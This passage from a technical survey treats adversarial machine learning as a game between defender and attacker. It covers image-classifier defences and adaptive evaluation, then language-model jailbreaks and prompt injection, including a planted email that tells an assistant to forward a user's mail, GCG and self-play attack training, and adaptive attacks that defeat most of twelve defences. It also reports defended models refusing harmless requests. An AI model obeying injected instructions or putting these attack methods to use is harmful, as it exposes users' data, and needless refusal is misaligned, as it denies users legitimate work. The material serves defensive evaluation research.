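They conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their figures support this for a defender who would otherwise randomise in secret, but they also suggest that admitting to a defence does very little harm. Publishing a model's parameters reveals far more. With full access, AutoAttack gives even the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench an error rate of 26%. When the attack had only the median defended stand-in to work from, it raised the average error rate of the 66 defended CIFAR-10 models to just 25%, even though most of them are less robust than that network.

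### When the defender doesn't know the attacker

According to Brückner and colleagues, playing a Nash equilibrium also requires both players to know each other's costs and options. A provider can often only guess at the spammer's, as with the price ρ.

*Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) replaces the known costs with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the attacker's possible costs. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) describes the resulting game, in which the attacker knows how much it cares about the prediction for each data point, but the defender knows only the prior. In a Bayesian equilibrium, the defender's model minimises the defender's average cost over the prior, and every type of attacker plays a best response to that model. If the prior puts all its probability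 on one type, this becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which there is only one such equilibrium. Guo and colleagues note that these conditions cover only quadratic costs, and they extend the result to other smooth, convex costs, including the logistic loss common in spam filtering.

The players in these papers move simultaneously, but a defender who leads can use a prior in the same way. Suppose that in the single-message game the penalty for changing the feature is (ρ/2)(x′ − 1)², and that ρ is equally likely to be ½ or 2. The attacker's best response is x′ = 1 − w/ρ, so it moves the feature further when ρ is smaller. The table gives the defender's payoff for three ways of choosing w.

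| The defender prepares for | w | Payoff if ρ = ½ | Payoff if ρ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = ½ | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| ρ = 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Both, with equal odds | 0.29 | 0.082 | 0.204 | 0.143 |

Using the prior gives the best average result, but assuming that changes are easy for the spammer is almost as good. Assuming that they are hard is much worse, because a spammer who can make changes easily will exploit the large weight. In this game, a defender who is unsure does better by overestimating the attacker's ability to adapt than by underestimating it.

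*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* shows that a defender can plan for several types of attacker using one number per type, even when there are many possible inputs. That number is G, the largest average gain the defender will let that type make. For example, a thief might gain the amount A of a fraudulent payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. To hold the thief's average gain to G, the detector has to flag the payment with probability 1 − G/A. With G = €70, it flags a €700 payment 90% of the time and a €100 payment 30% of the time, and it never flags payments below €70.

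A thief who also loses €100 when the detector flags a payment is easier to deter. To hold this thief to €70, the detector needs to flag the €700 payment with a probability of only (700 − 70)/(700 + 100), or 79%. A detector that can't distinguish the two thieves uses the higher probability, 90%. The best values of G depend on how common each type is and on the cost of false alarms. The defender needs a list of the possible types and their payoffs, but doesn't need to know which type it faces.

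### Attackers who make mistakes

Even an attacker with known goals may not find its best response. Economists often model this with quantal response, in which a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(λ × payoff). At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows, the player becomes more likely to pick the best one. With two options that have payoffs of 2 and 1, for example, the player picks the better option 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 5.

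A defender who expects the attacker to respond perfectly may rely on very small differences in the attacker's payoffs. In the earlier game of two filters and two campaigns, the defender did best by using filter A just under half the time. At 49%, the attacker's payoffs were 0.49 for campaign 1 and 0.51 for campaign 2, and the defender counted on the attacker choosing campaign 2. But an attacker with λ = 10 chooses campaign 2 only 55% of the time.

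| Probability of filter A | Payoff against a perfect attacker | Payoff against λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 3.49 | 2.59 |
| 0.32 | 3.32 | 3.27 |

The second row is the best commitment against the imperfect attacker. By choosing it, the defender gives up 0.17 if the attacker turns out to be perfect and gains 0.68 if the attacker is imperfect.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of insurance in network security rather than classification. The defender places a decoy on one machine in a network, chosen at random with odds the attacker knows. The attacker then picks a machine to attack. The standard Stackelberg solution makes several machines equally attractive to the attacker and assumes the attacker will pick the one that suits the defender best. An attacker that follows quantal response instead splits its attacks evenly among them.

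In the main game, with 16 machines, the standard strategy had a predicted payoff of −76.92 for the defender, but the actual payoff was about −77.4. Strategies designed for imperfect attackers did better by 0.03 to 0.49 points in all 36 combinations of assumed and actual λ, so a wrong guess about λ did little harm. The gains were small because the tied machines were worth similar amounts to the defender. In a version with an older vulnerability scoring system, the tied machines differed much more in value, and the standard solution overestimated the defender's payoff by about 17 points.

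Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175%, from 25 variants of the game with rescaled payoffs. These gains are hard to reconcile with the main game's average payoffs of −77.25 and −77.44, which differ by about 0.2%, so the differences in points are safer to rely on than the percentages.

They also tested one fixed strategy, designed for λ = 2, against 18 attackers, some of whom made different kinds of mistakes. It beat the standard strategy against 12 of them and practically tied with it against two. It did worse than the standard strategy, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other four, who mostly or always chose a single best target.

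In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes can only help a defender who plays its min-max strategy, since that strategy already allows for the worst attack. But mistakes can hurt the defender when the attacker has its own goals, because the attacker's second-best target may be worse for the defender. In Rahman and colleagues' eight-machine game, the defender's best possible payoff fell from −48.94 against a perfect attacker to −51.19 against a less accurate one (λ = 0.5), then rose to −47.34 against a nearly random one (λ = 0.1).

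## Why a defence must be tested by attackers who adapt to it

A defender who leads should judge a model by its loss after the attacker's best response. Testers rarely know that response, so they measure the loss under the attacks they can find. If the attacker is purely hostile and S is the set of allowed attacks, any attack a₀ in S satisfies

L(θ, a₀) ≤ maximum over a in S of L(θ, a).

An attack can therefore show that a defence is weak, but not that it is robust. If PGD lowers a classifier's accuracy to 60%, its robust accuracy is at most 60% and could be 0%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack works.

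Testers can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 4 of 10 images, with 2 images in common. Either attack alone leaves the model with 60% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image fools it on 6 images and leaves 40%.

A static test uses attacks chosen before the defence existed, so it evaluates the defence as if the attacker moved first. In the earlier game with error rates of 0.9 and 0.2, a provider that tests classifier B only with attack 1 measures an error rate of 0.2, but a spammer who sees the classifier will choose attack 2 and raise the error rate to 0.9.

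Tuning a defence against a fixed attack a₀ makes this worse, because it moves the loss towards the minimum over θ of L(θ, a₀), which is never higher than the min-max value and may be far below it. Athalye and colleagues therefore require testers to build the attack after the designers have settled every detail of the defence. If the designers then change anything, the testing has to start again.

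The inequality applies only to purely hostile attackers. If a spammer pays for each change, a test is too pessimistic when it includes attacks that would lose money, like the complete rewrites in the earlier example. But the tester still has to work out the spammer's reply to each new filter.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, those who knew all its parameters, and those who knew only how its builders had trained it and had to develop their attacks on a substitute.

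Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. One detector, which examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of unaltered images.

Carlini and Wagner wrote new attacks for attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Against some detectors, they treated "altered" as an extra class and attacked the classifier and detector as one network. The extra class's score was the highest ordinary class score multiplied by one plus the detector's score. If the highest ordinary score is 5 and the detector's score is 0.2, the extra class scores 6 and the system rejects the image. The attacker has to push the detector's score below zero so that a wrong ordinary class scores highest.

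No detector withstood these attacks. One detector had caught 98.5% of the digits altered by the unaware attacker, but the tailored attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average. An attacker with a stand-in succeeded 98% of the time, though with larger changes.

Another detector worked on MNIST because the borders of its handwritten digit images are almost always blank, and ordinary attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker who knows this can leave the borders unchanged. On CIFAR-10, this difference between clean and attacked images disappears.

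The most resistant detector ran each image through the network 30 times with random neurons switched off, and rejected images whose outputs varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images made by the extra-class attack. Carlini and Wagner then searched for changes that fooled many of these randomly altered networks at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first adaptive attack, they would have greatly overestimated this detector.

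### Gradients that mislead the attack

A defence can block the search for an attack without removing the attack. Suppose a classifier rounds a pixel to one decimal place, subtracts 0.55, and answers correctly if the result is positive. A pixel at 0.62 rounds to 0.6, which gives 0.05, a correct answer. An attacker with ε = 0.1 could lower the pixel to 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and gives −0.05, an error. But PGD starting at 0.62 doesn't find this error, because a tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero.

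Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. The attacker gets past the rounding by applying it when computing the classifier's output but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The slope is then 1, and the attacker lowers the pixel until the error appears.

Randomness can also make the gradient unreliable. If a defence resizes every image at random, the gradient for one size may be useless for another, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large. The attacker can then search among images that the chain leaves unchanged.

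Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to examine the nine methods at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The table gives some of the accuracies before and after.

| Defence | Data set | Designers' figure | Adaptive attack |
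|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of on-off switches | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Replacing the image with a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Filtering the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The two methods that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with an accuracy of 47%, and a closely related method. Adding the switch encoding to adversarial training lowered its accuracy to 30%, because the attacker simulated during training could not find the model's errors.

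Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs, most of which follow because a best response can't get worse when the attacker gains options. The search has probably failed if an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, if random guessing finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses, or if one gradient step works better than many. A larger ε should help the attacker, and with no limit on the changes every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole image.

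The switch encoding showed one of these signs from the start. Attacks transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own attack, with full access, left it at 80%. A defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak, because the list doesn't cover every way a search can fail.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences that designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and defeated every one. Designers often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack written for a different defence.

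One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useless. The designers intended this and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the abrupt changes by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the image before each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps.

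Another defence compared the classifier's scores for an image with and without random noise. It rejected the image if noise often changed the answer or if the classifier's confidence in its original answer was unusually high. The designers had tried an attack that withstood the noise, but it also raised the confidence to unusual levels, and they reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise as they computed the changes, and the detector caught none of the altered images.

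An attacker could fool one classifier without altering the image. The classifier relied on so few random draws that it misclassified the same image on 5% to 10% of attempts. Even at 5%, an attacker who sends the image 14 times has a more than 50% chance of at least one error.

We can't infer from these results what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas. The 2018 sample is more representative, since it covers every eligible paper at one conference. But the attacks themselves are hard to dispute, because in 2020 the designers of all but one of the thirteen defences agreed that they worked, and the remaining group didn't reply.

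Athalye and colleagues defeated JPEG compression as a defence in 2018, and simple image transformations still fail against attackers who adapt to them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested such transformations on web-shop pages that AI agents read as images. When the attacker didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Adaptive attacks cut these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

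### A standard set of attacks

Adaptive tests take a lot of work, and their results are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every model. Two are versions of APGD with different objectives. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack applies random changes without using gradients. The model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

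One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which helps against overconfident models. Suppose the true class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. If the designers multiply all the scores by 100, the model's answers stay the same, but the probabilities of the wrong classes become so small that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The ratio divides the true class's lead, 5 − 3, by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, 5 − 1. It is 0.5 at either scale, so the attacker can still work to lower it.

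AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, put an end to many careless tests that used too few steps or badly chosen settings, and the accuracies measured with it were almost always lower than those designers had published. But once designers know the four attacks, the attacker is in effect the leader and the designers are followers. If they try many ideas and keep the one with the best AutoAttack score, they may choose a defence that only stops those four attacks.

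*RobustBench* (2020) describes how the leaderboard's organisers flag models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable, invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, and list the worst result in a separate column. At the time, the only flagged model came from Xiao and colleagues, who had invented k-winners-take-all.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose which attacks to combine. This may produce a stronger test, but the test is just as static if testers apply the same combination to every later defence.

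Some researchers treat AutoAttack as a substitute for adaptive testing. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that asks for adaptive attacks, then presents AutoAttack as a response to it. This substitution is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative, but much less so for a new kind of defence.

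### AI agents that write the attacks

AI agents may reduce the work that adaptive tests require. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 use code from research projects, which is often messy and poorly documented. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose creators rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the usual perturbation budget. It succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

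In the version from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and broke 11. Most of its failures were therefore software problems that came before any real attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. Each defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 to attempt, depending on the model.

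By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so current ones would probably do better.

A score of 100% may be impossible because some defences work. For example, AutoAttack leaves the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with just over half of its clean accuracy, so the attack would not count as a success.

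Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. An agent that reads the code and writes a new attack for each defence doesn't depend on a single strategy. Agents can also improve the general methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones at attacking language models.

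### Certified defences

Attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy. A certified defence supplies a lower bound, by proving for individual images that no change within the budget can alter the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds, so

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

For a linear classifier the bounds are equal, because the formula for the attacked margin gives the exact worst case. For deep networks the exact calculation usually takes too much computation. A faster method calculates the range of values each neuron can take, layer by layer, but it can underestimate the network's robustness.

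Suppose the input x is 0.5 and an attacker can change it by up to ε = 0.1. One neuron outputs x, another outputs x − 0.3, and the answer is right if the first output minus the second is above 0.2. The difference is always 0.3, so no attack can succeed. The first output ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. But a method that treats these ranges as independent allows for a difference as small as 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which is below 0.2, so the proof fails.

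Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and returns the network's most common answer. If the network gives the right answer on a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above ½, the majority answer stays right for every change whose Euclidean length is less than

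R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof uses the fact that the noisy copies of the original image and those of the altered one have overlapping distributions, which limits how much the network's answers can differ between them. In the worst case, the network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the change, and a change of length r lowers the probability of a correct answer from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers it from 90% to 75%, and it reaches 50% at 0.64. Since the argument uses nothing about the network except p, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

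The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who may change every pixel. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. Even if the network is right on all 100,000 noisy copies, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives R = 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.95, far below 1.74. With σ = 0.5, R is 1.91, which is large enough, but the network then has to recognise much noisier images.

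On ImageNet, with images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 produces a change of length 6.1. Certifying against a change of that length with the same number of copies would require σ to be at least 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Noise that strong would hide almost all of the picture in every copy. The certificate is therefore useful for changes of small total length, but hardly useful for the per-pixel budget in the usual ImageNet tests.

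### Costs, skill and the choice of budget

Athalye and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially cap the attacker's computation, even though real attackers have limited time and money and a worst-case test may therefore exaggerate the danger. In their view, a defence that takes ten seconds per image to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

This reply is convincing when attackers can reuse their work. An attack that costs €10,000 to develop and earns €0.50 per message recovers its cost after 20,000 messages. The reply is weaker when each attempt is expensive or risky, as when a thief tests stolen cards. The attacker's payoff should then include that expense or risk, as it does in the Stackelberg prediction game. The tester still has to search hard, because the cheapest attack may cost less than any found so far.

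Making attacks harder can be worthwhile even if the defence eventually fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that developers have made the safeguards of leading AI systems much harder to get around, although experts and algorithms still do so consistently. Test results should therefore include the attacker's budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested AI agents and found that attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% within 15 rounds.

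Adaptive tests also depend on the tester's skill, as the detector with randomly switched-off neurons showed. If the attacker is purely hostile, a weak tester always makes a defence look stronger than it is. Designers who test their own work have little reason to look for better attacks once theirs fail. Outsiders can check the work if they can get the code, which has become easier. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 had no publicly released code, whereas all thirteen groups in the 2020 study published theirs or supplied it on request.

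Image classifiers are also relatively easy to test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far better than any person could, while most new attacks in computer security come from human ingenuity. When every attack fails, the tester can at least limit the claim to what was tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes only that the defence held in the paper's own test, which used one weak model and one family of attacks.

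Finally, neither attacks nor certificates cover changes outside the assumed budget. Athalye and colleagues warn that training against per-pixel changes gives only limited robustness to changes bounded in other ways. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that the usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images. But AutoAttack doesn't try to avoid detection, and the detectors Carlini and Wagner tested also did much better against attackers who didn't know about them. A provider who relies on such a detector has to test it together with the classifier, against an attacker who tries to fool both.

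Enlarging the set of allowed changes never lowers the worst-case loss, so a robustness figure means little unless the designers also state the set. Athalye and colleagues recommend specific claims, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. This claim does not cover an image rotated by ten degrees, because the rotation may change many pixels by more than ε even though the image looks almost the same to a person.

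## Language models: training against attackers and testing with them

The designers of an image classifier can state exactly which changes an attacker may make. This is much harder for a language model, because almost any text might be an attack.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model reads while working for the user. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's new emails. One email may contain instructions to forward the others to the attacker, who gets the user's private mail if the assistant follows them.

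In both cases, the developer releases a model and attackers then look for its weaknesses. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) lists this contest as an application of Stackelberg games, alongside security patrols and road tolls.

### What changes when the attacker writes text

Mądry and colleagues could limit the change to each pixel to ε, but words have no such scale. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Researchers therefore replace the distance limit with a judgement about meaning. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to rewrite requests and a second, the judge, to reject any version that changes what is requested.

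Deciding whether an attack has worked also takes judgement. For jailbreaks, a judge model usually decides, and an attacker can learn to exploit its scoring. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was poor evidence of how well the defence worked. Prompt injections are easier to score when the attacker wants the model to take a specific action. Shi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model calls a function that passes the user's private data to the attacker.

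Their attacker doesn't know the user's data d in advance, or exactly what the user will ask, u. It has to plant a single text a that works in as many conversations as possible:

maximise over a the average over (u, d) of [ 1 if the model leaks d after reading u and a, and 0 otherwise ].

It therefore needs a compromise, like an attacker who has to add the same pattern to every image.

This maximisation is slow. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens, and an attacker can't move gradually from one string to another. The best-known gradient attack, GCG, uses gradients to guess which tokens to replace and then tries the replacements. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token attack. Mądry and colleagues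 needed seven gradient steps per image.

The attacker may also maximise the wrong quantity, as with cross-entropy for images. The attacks in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) maximise the probability that the model's reply opens with agreement, but a reply can open that way and still contain nothing harmful.

### Training on old and new attacks

The simplest training method is to collect attacks that have worked, pair each with the reply the model should have given, and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The attacks are fixed before training begins, so the defender prepares for an attacker who never reacts to the new model.

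*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this method that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The defender soon gave almost no harmful replies to the training attacks. But for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, training only reduced the success rate of disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak collection from 74.2% to 50.5%.

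Developers can instead train an attacker against the current model, fine-tune the model on the resulting attacks, and repeat. The attacker then approximates a best response, but only to the version it trained against. Paulus and colleagues warn that alternating in this way can be inefficient and unstable, a problem that also affected linear classifiers when the players took turns. Computing new attacks for every update would be closer to how image models are trained for robustness, but Liu and colleagues note that in earlier work a single attack sometimes took hours.

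Latent adversarial training avoids the search through text by having the simulated attacker perturb the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. Activations vary continuously, so the attacker can follow a gradient and the designer can again set a distance limit. The attacker then approximates a best response more closely, but in a different game, because there may be no text that produces the perturbed activations.

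In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained this way gave almost no harmful answers but also refused most harmless requests. On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models may have become too cautious because they had trained against perturbations that no real attacker could cause.

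### Training both players together

In Liu and colleagues' own method, self-play, one model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. As the defender, it replies to the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model then scores whether each reply is harmful and whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each score is worth 1 point, the main payoffs are as follows.

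| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The harmless requests keep the defender from learning to refuse everything. The attacker also receives a reward for preserving the intent of the original request, so the full game is not quite zero-sum.

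For a simpler zero-sum game, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium replies safely to every prompt. In that game, a refusal always scores 0 and a harmful reply scores less. The defender can refuse everything, so its equilibrium payoff is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

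The theorem concerns safety as the judge model scores it. It does not guarantee usefulness, since a defender that refuses everything also satisfies it. The theorem also does not show that training will reach an equilibrium.

Self-play did better than training on fixed attacks. It reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-14B to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for training on fixed attacks. PAIR, a program that uses a language model to revise failed jailbreaks, succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% before training. The model was much less robust to X-Teaming, in which AI agents plan an attack over several messages, and whose success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

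Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play. This is expected from game theory, because the best response to a fixed defender is to keep exploiting its weakest point, and that stops working once the defender learns.

Paulus and colleagues object to using one model for both roles, because a model that can write harmful attacks is not safe to deploy. They train two separate models and drop the zero-sum payoffs, because with them the attacker would win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor an answer. Their attacker instead gains when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

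They argue that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium, since the defender can work out the best reply to each prompt regardless of how often the attacker sends it. If a real model's replies could each be set separately, the defender would not be at a disadvantage from moving first. But training a network on one prompt changes its replies to others, and no training run covers every prompt. The argument also relies on the defender being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If both kinds of request can have the same wording, the best reply depends on how often attackers use that wording.

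The table gives the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreaks. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to revise its attempts.

| Attack | Original model | Self-play | Separate attacker and defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |

Separate models did far better against PAIR and TAP, which write attacks in ordinary language, as the training attacker did. The two methods performed about equally against GCG, which often produces strings that look like nonsense. Paulus and colleagues ran all three attacks with default settings, so attackers who tailored their methods to these models might do better.

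Little of the improvement came from training the attacker. In one run, the attacking model kept writing new prompts but did not learn to make them more effective. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 69.6% to 16.6% in that run and to 8.5% with an attacker that learned. On HarmBench's fixed prompts, it fell from 31.6% to 5.1% without a learning attacker and to 4.7% with one. Training also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests from 98.8% to 69.9%.

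Joint training can also fail if the defender improves too quickly. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts. If every attack in the group fails, all the scores are equal and the attacker learns nothing. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker first so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

### A conversation as a Stackelberg game

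Most of these methods treat an attack as a single message. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a whole conversation instead. In each round the defender accepts, refuses or redirects the request, and the attacker sees this reply before writing the next message. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and any other outcome gives both 0. Working backwards from the last round gives each player's best move at every earlier point.

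The model's main addition is that a harmless reply can make a later attack easier. Suppose that refusing a suspicious request ends the conversation, while redirecting it to a safer topic gives the attacker a 30% chance of a jailbreak in the next round. Both replies are safe in themselves, but refusing is worth 0 to the defender and redirecting is worth −0.3. A filter that checks each message separately would miss this difference.

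However, the payoffs make refusing everything an optimal strategy, because there is no penalty for turning away an honest user. Suppose instead that the penalty is 0.1 and only one in ten people who send such a message is an attacker. The defender then loses 0.09 on average by refusing and 0.03 by redirecting, so redirecting is better.

Solving the game exactly would require considering every possible message. Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, explores a sample of them with a search method from robot motion planning. It simulates how an attacker might continue from the current conversation and blocks the routes that lead to jailbreaks. It aims for what they call a local ε-equilibrium, where the current prompt is safe and the average success rate of similar prompts is at most ε. (This ε is a tolerance, not a perturbation budget.)

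An average is a weak guarantee against an attacker who can keep trying. If one similar prompt in 100 works, the condition holds with ε = 0.01, but an attacker who tries 100 similar prompts at random has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A Stackelberg leader would need to consider the most successful prompt nearby.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

By 2025, designers mostly tested language-model defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or briefly ran general attack programs without adapting them to the defence. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported adaptive attacks on twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

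The team used four kinds of attacker and chose those that seemed most promising against each defence. One followed gradients, as GCG does. Another was a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which had five tries per session to improve an attack. A third used evolutionary search, in which a language model varied the best attempts so far and another model scored the results. The fourth kind was human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

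The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra markers or reminders in the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | A protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | 90% or more |
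| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | A hidden second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Static tests can greatly overstate a model's robustness. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars, had a success rate of only 2% against MetaSecAlign, but evolutionary search raised it to 96%. MetaSecAlign's training did make attacks take more queries, with a median of 37 before the first success, compared with 14 for the Llama model it was built on.

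PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it also blocked much legitimate work. With PIGuard, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without a defence.

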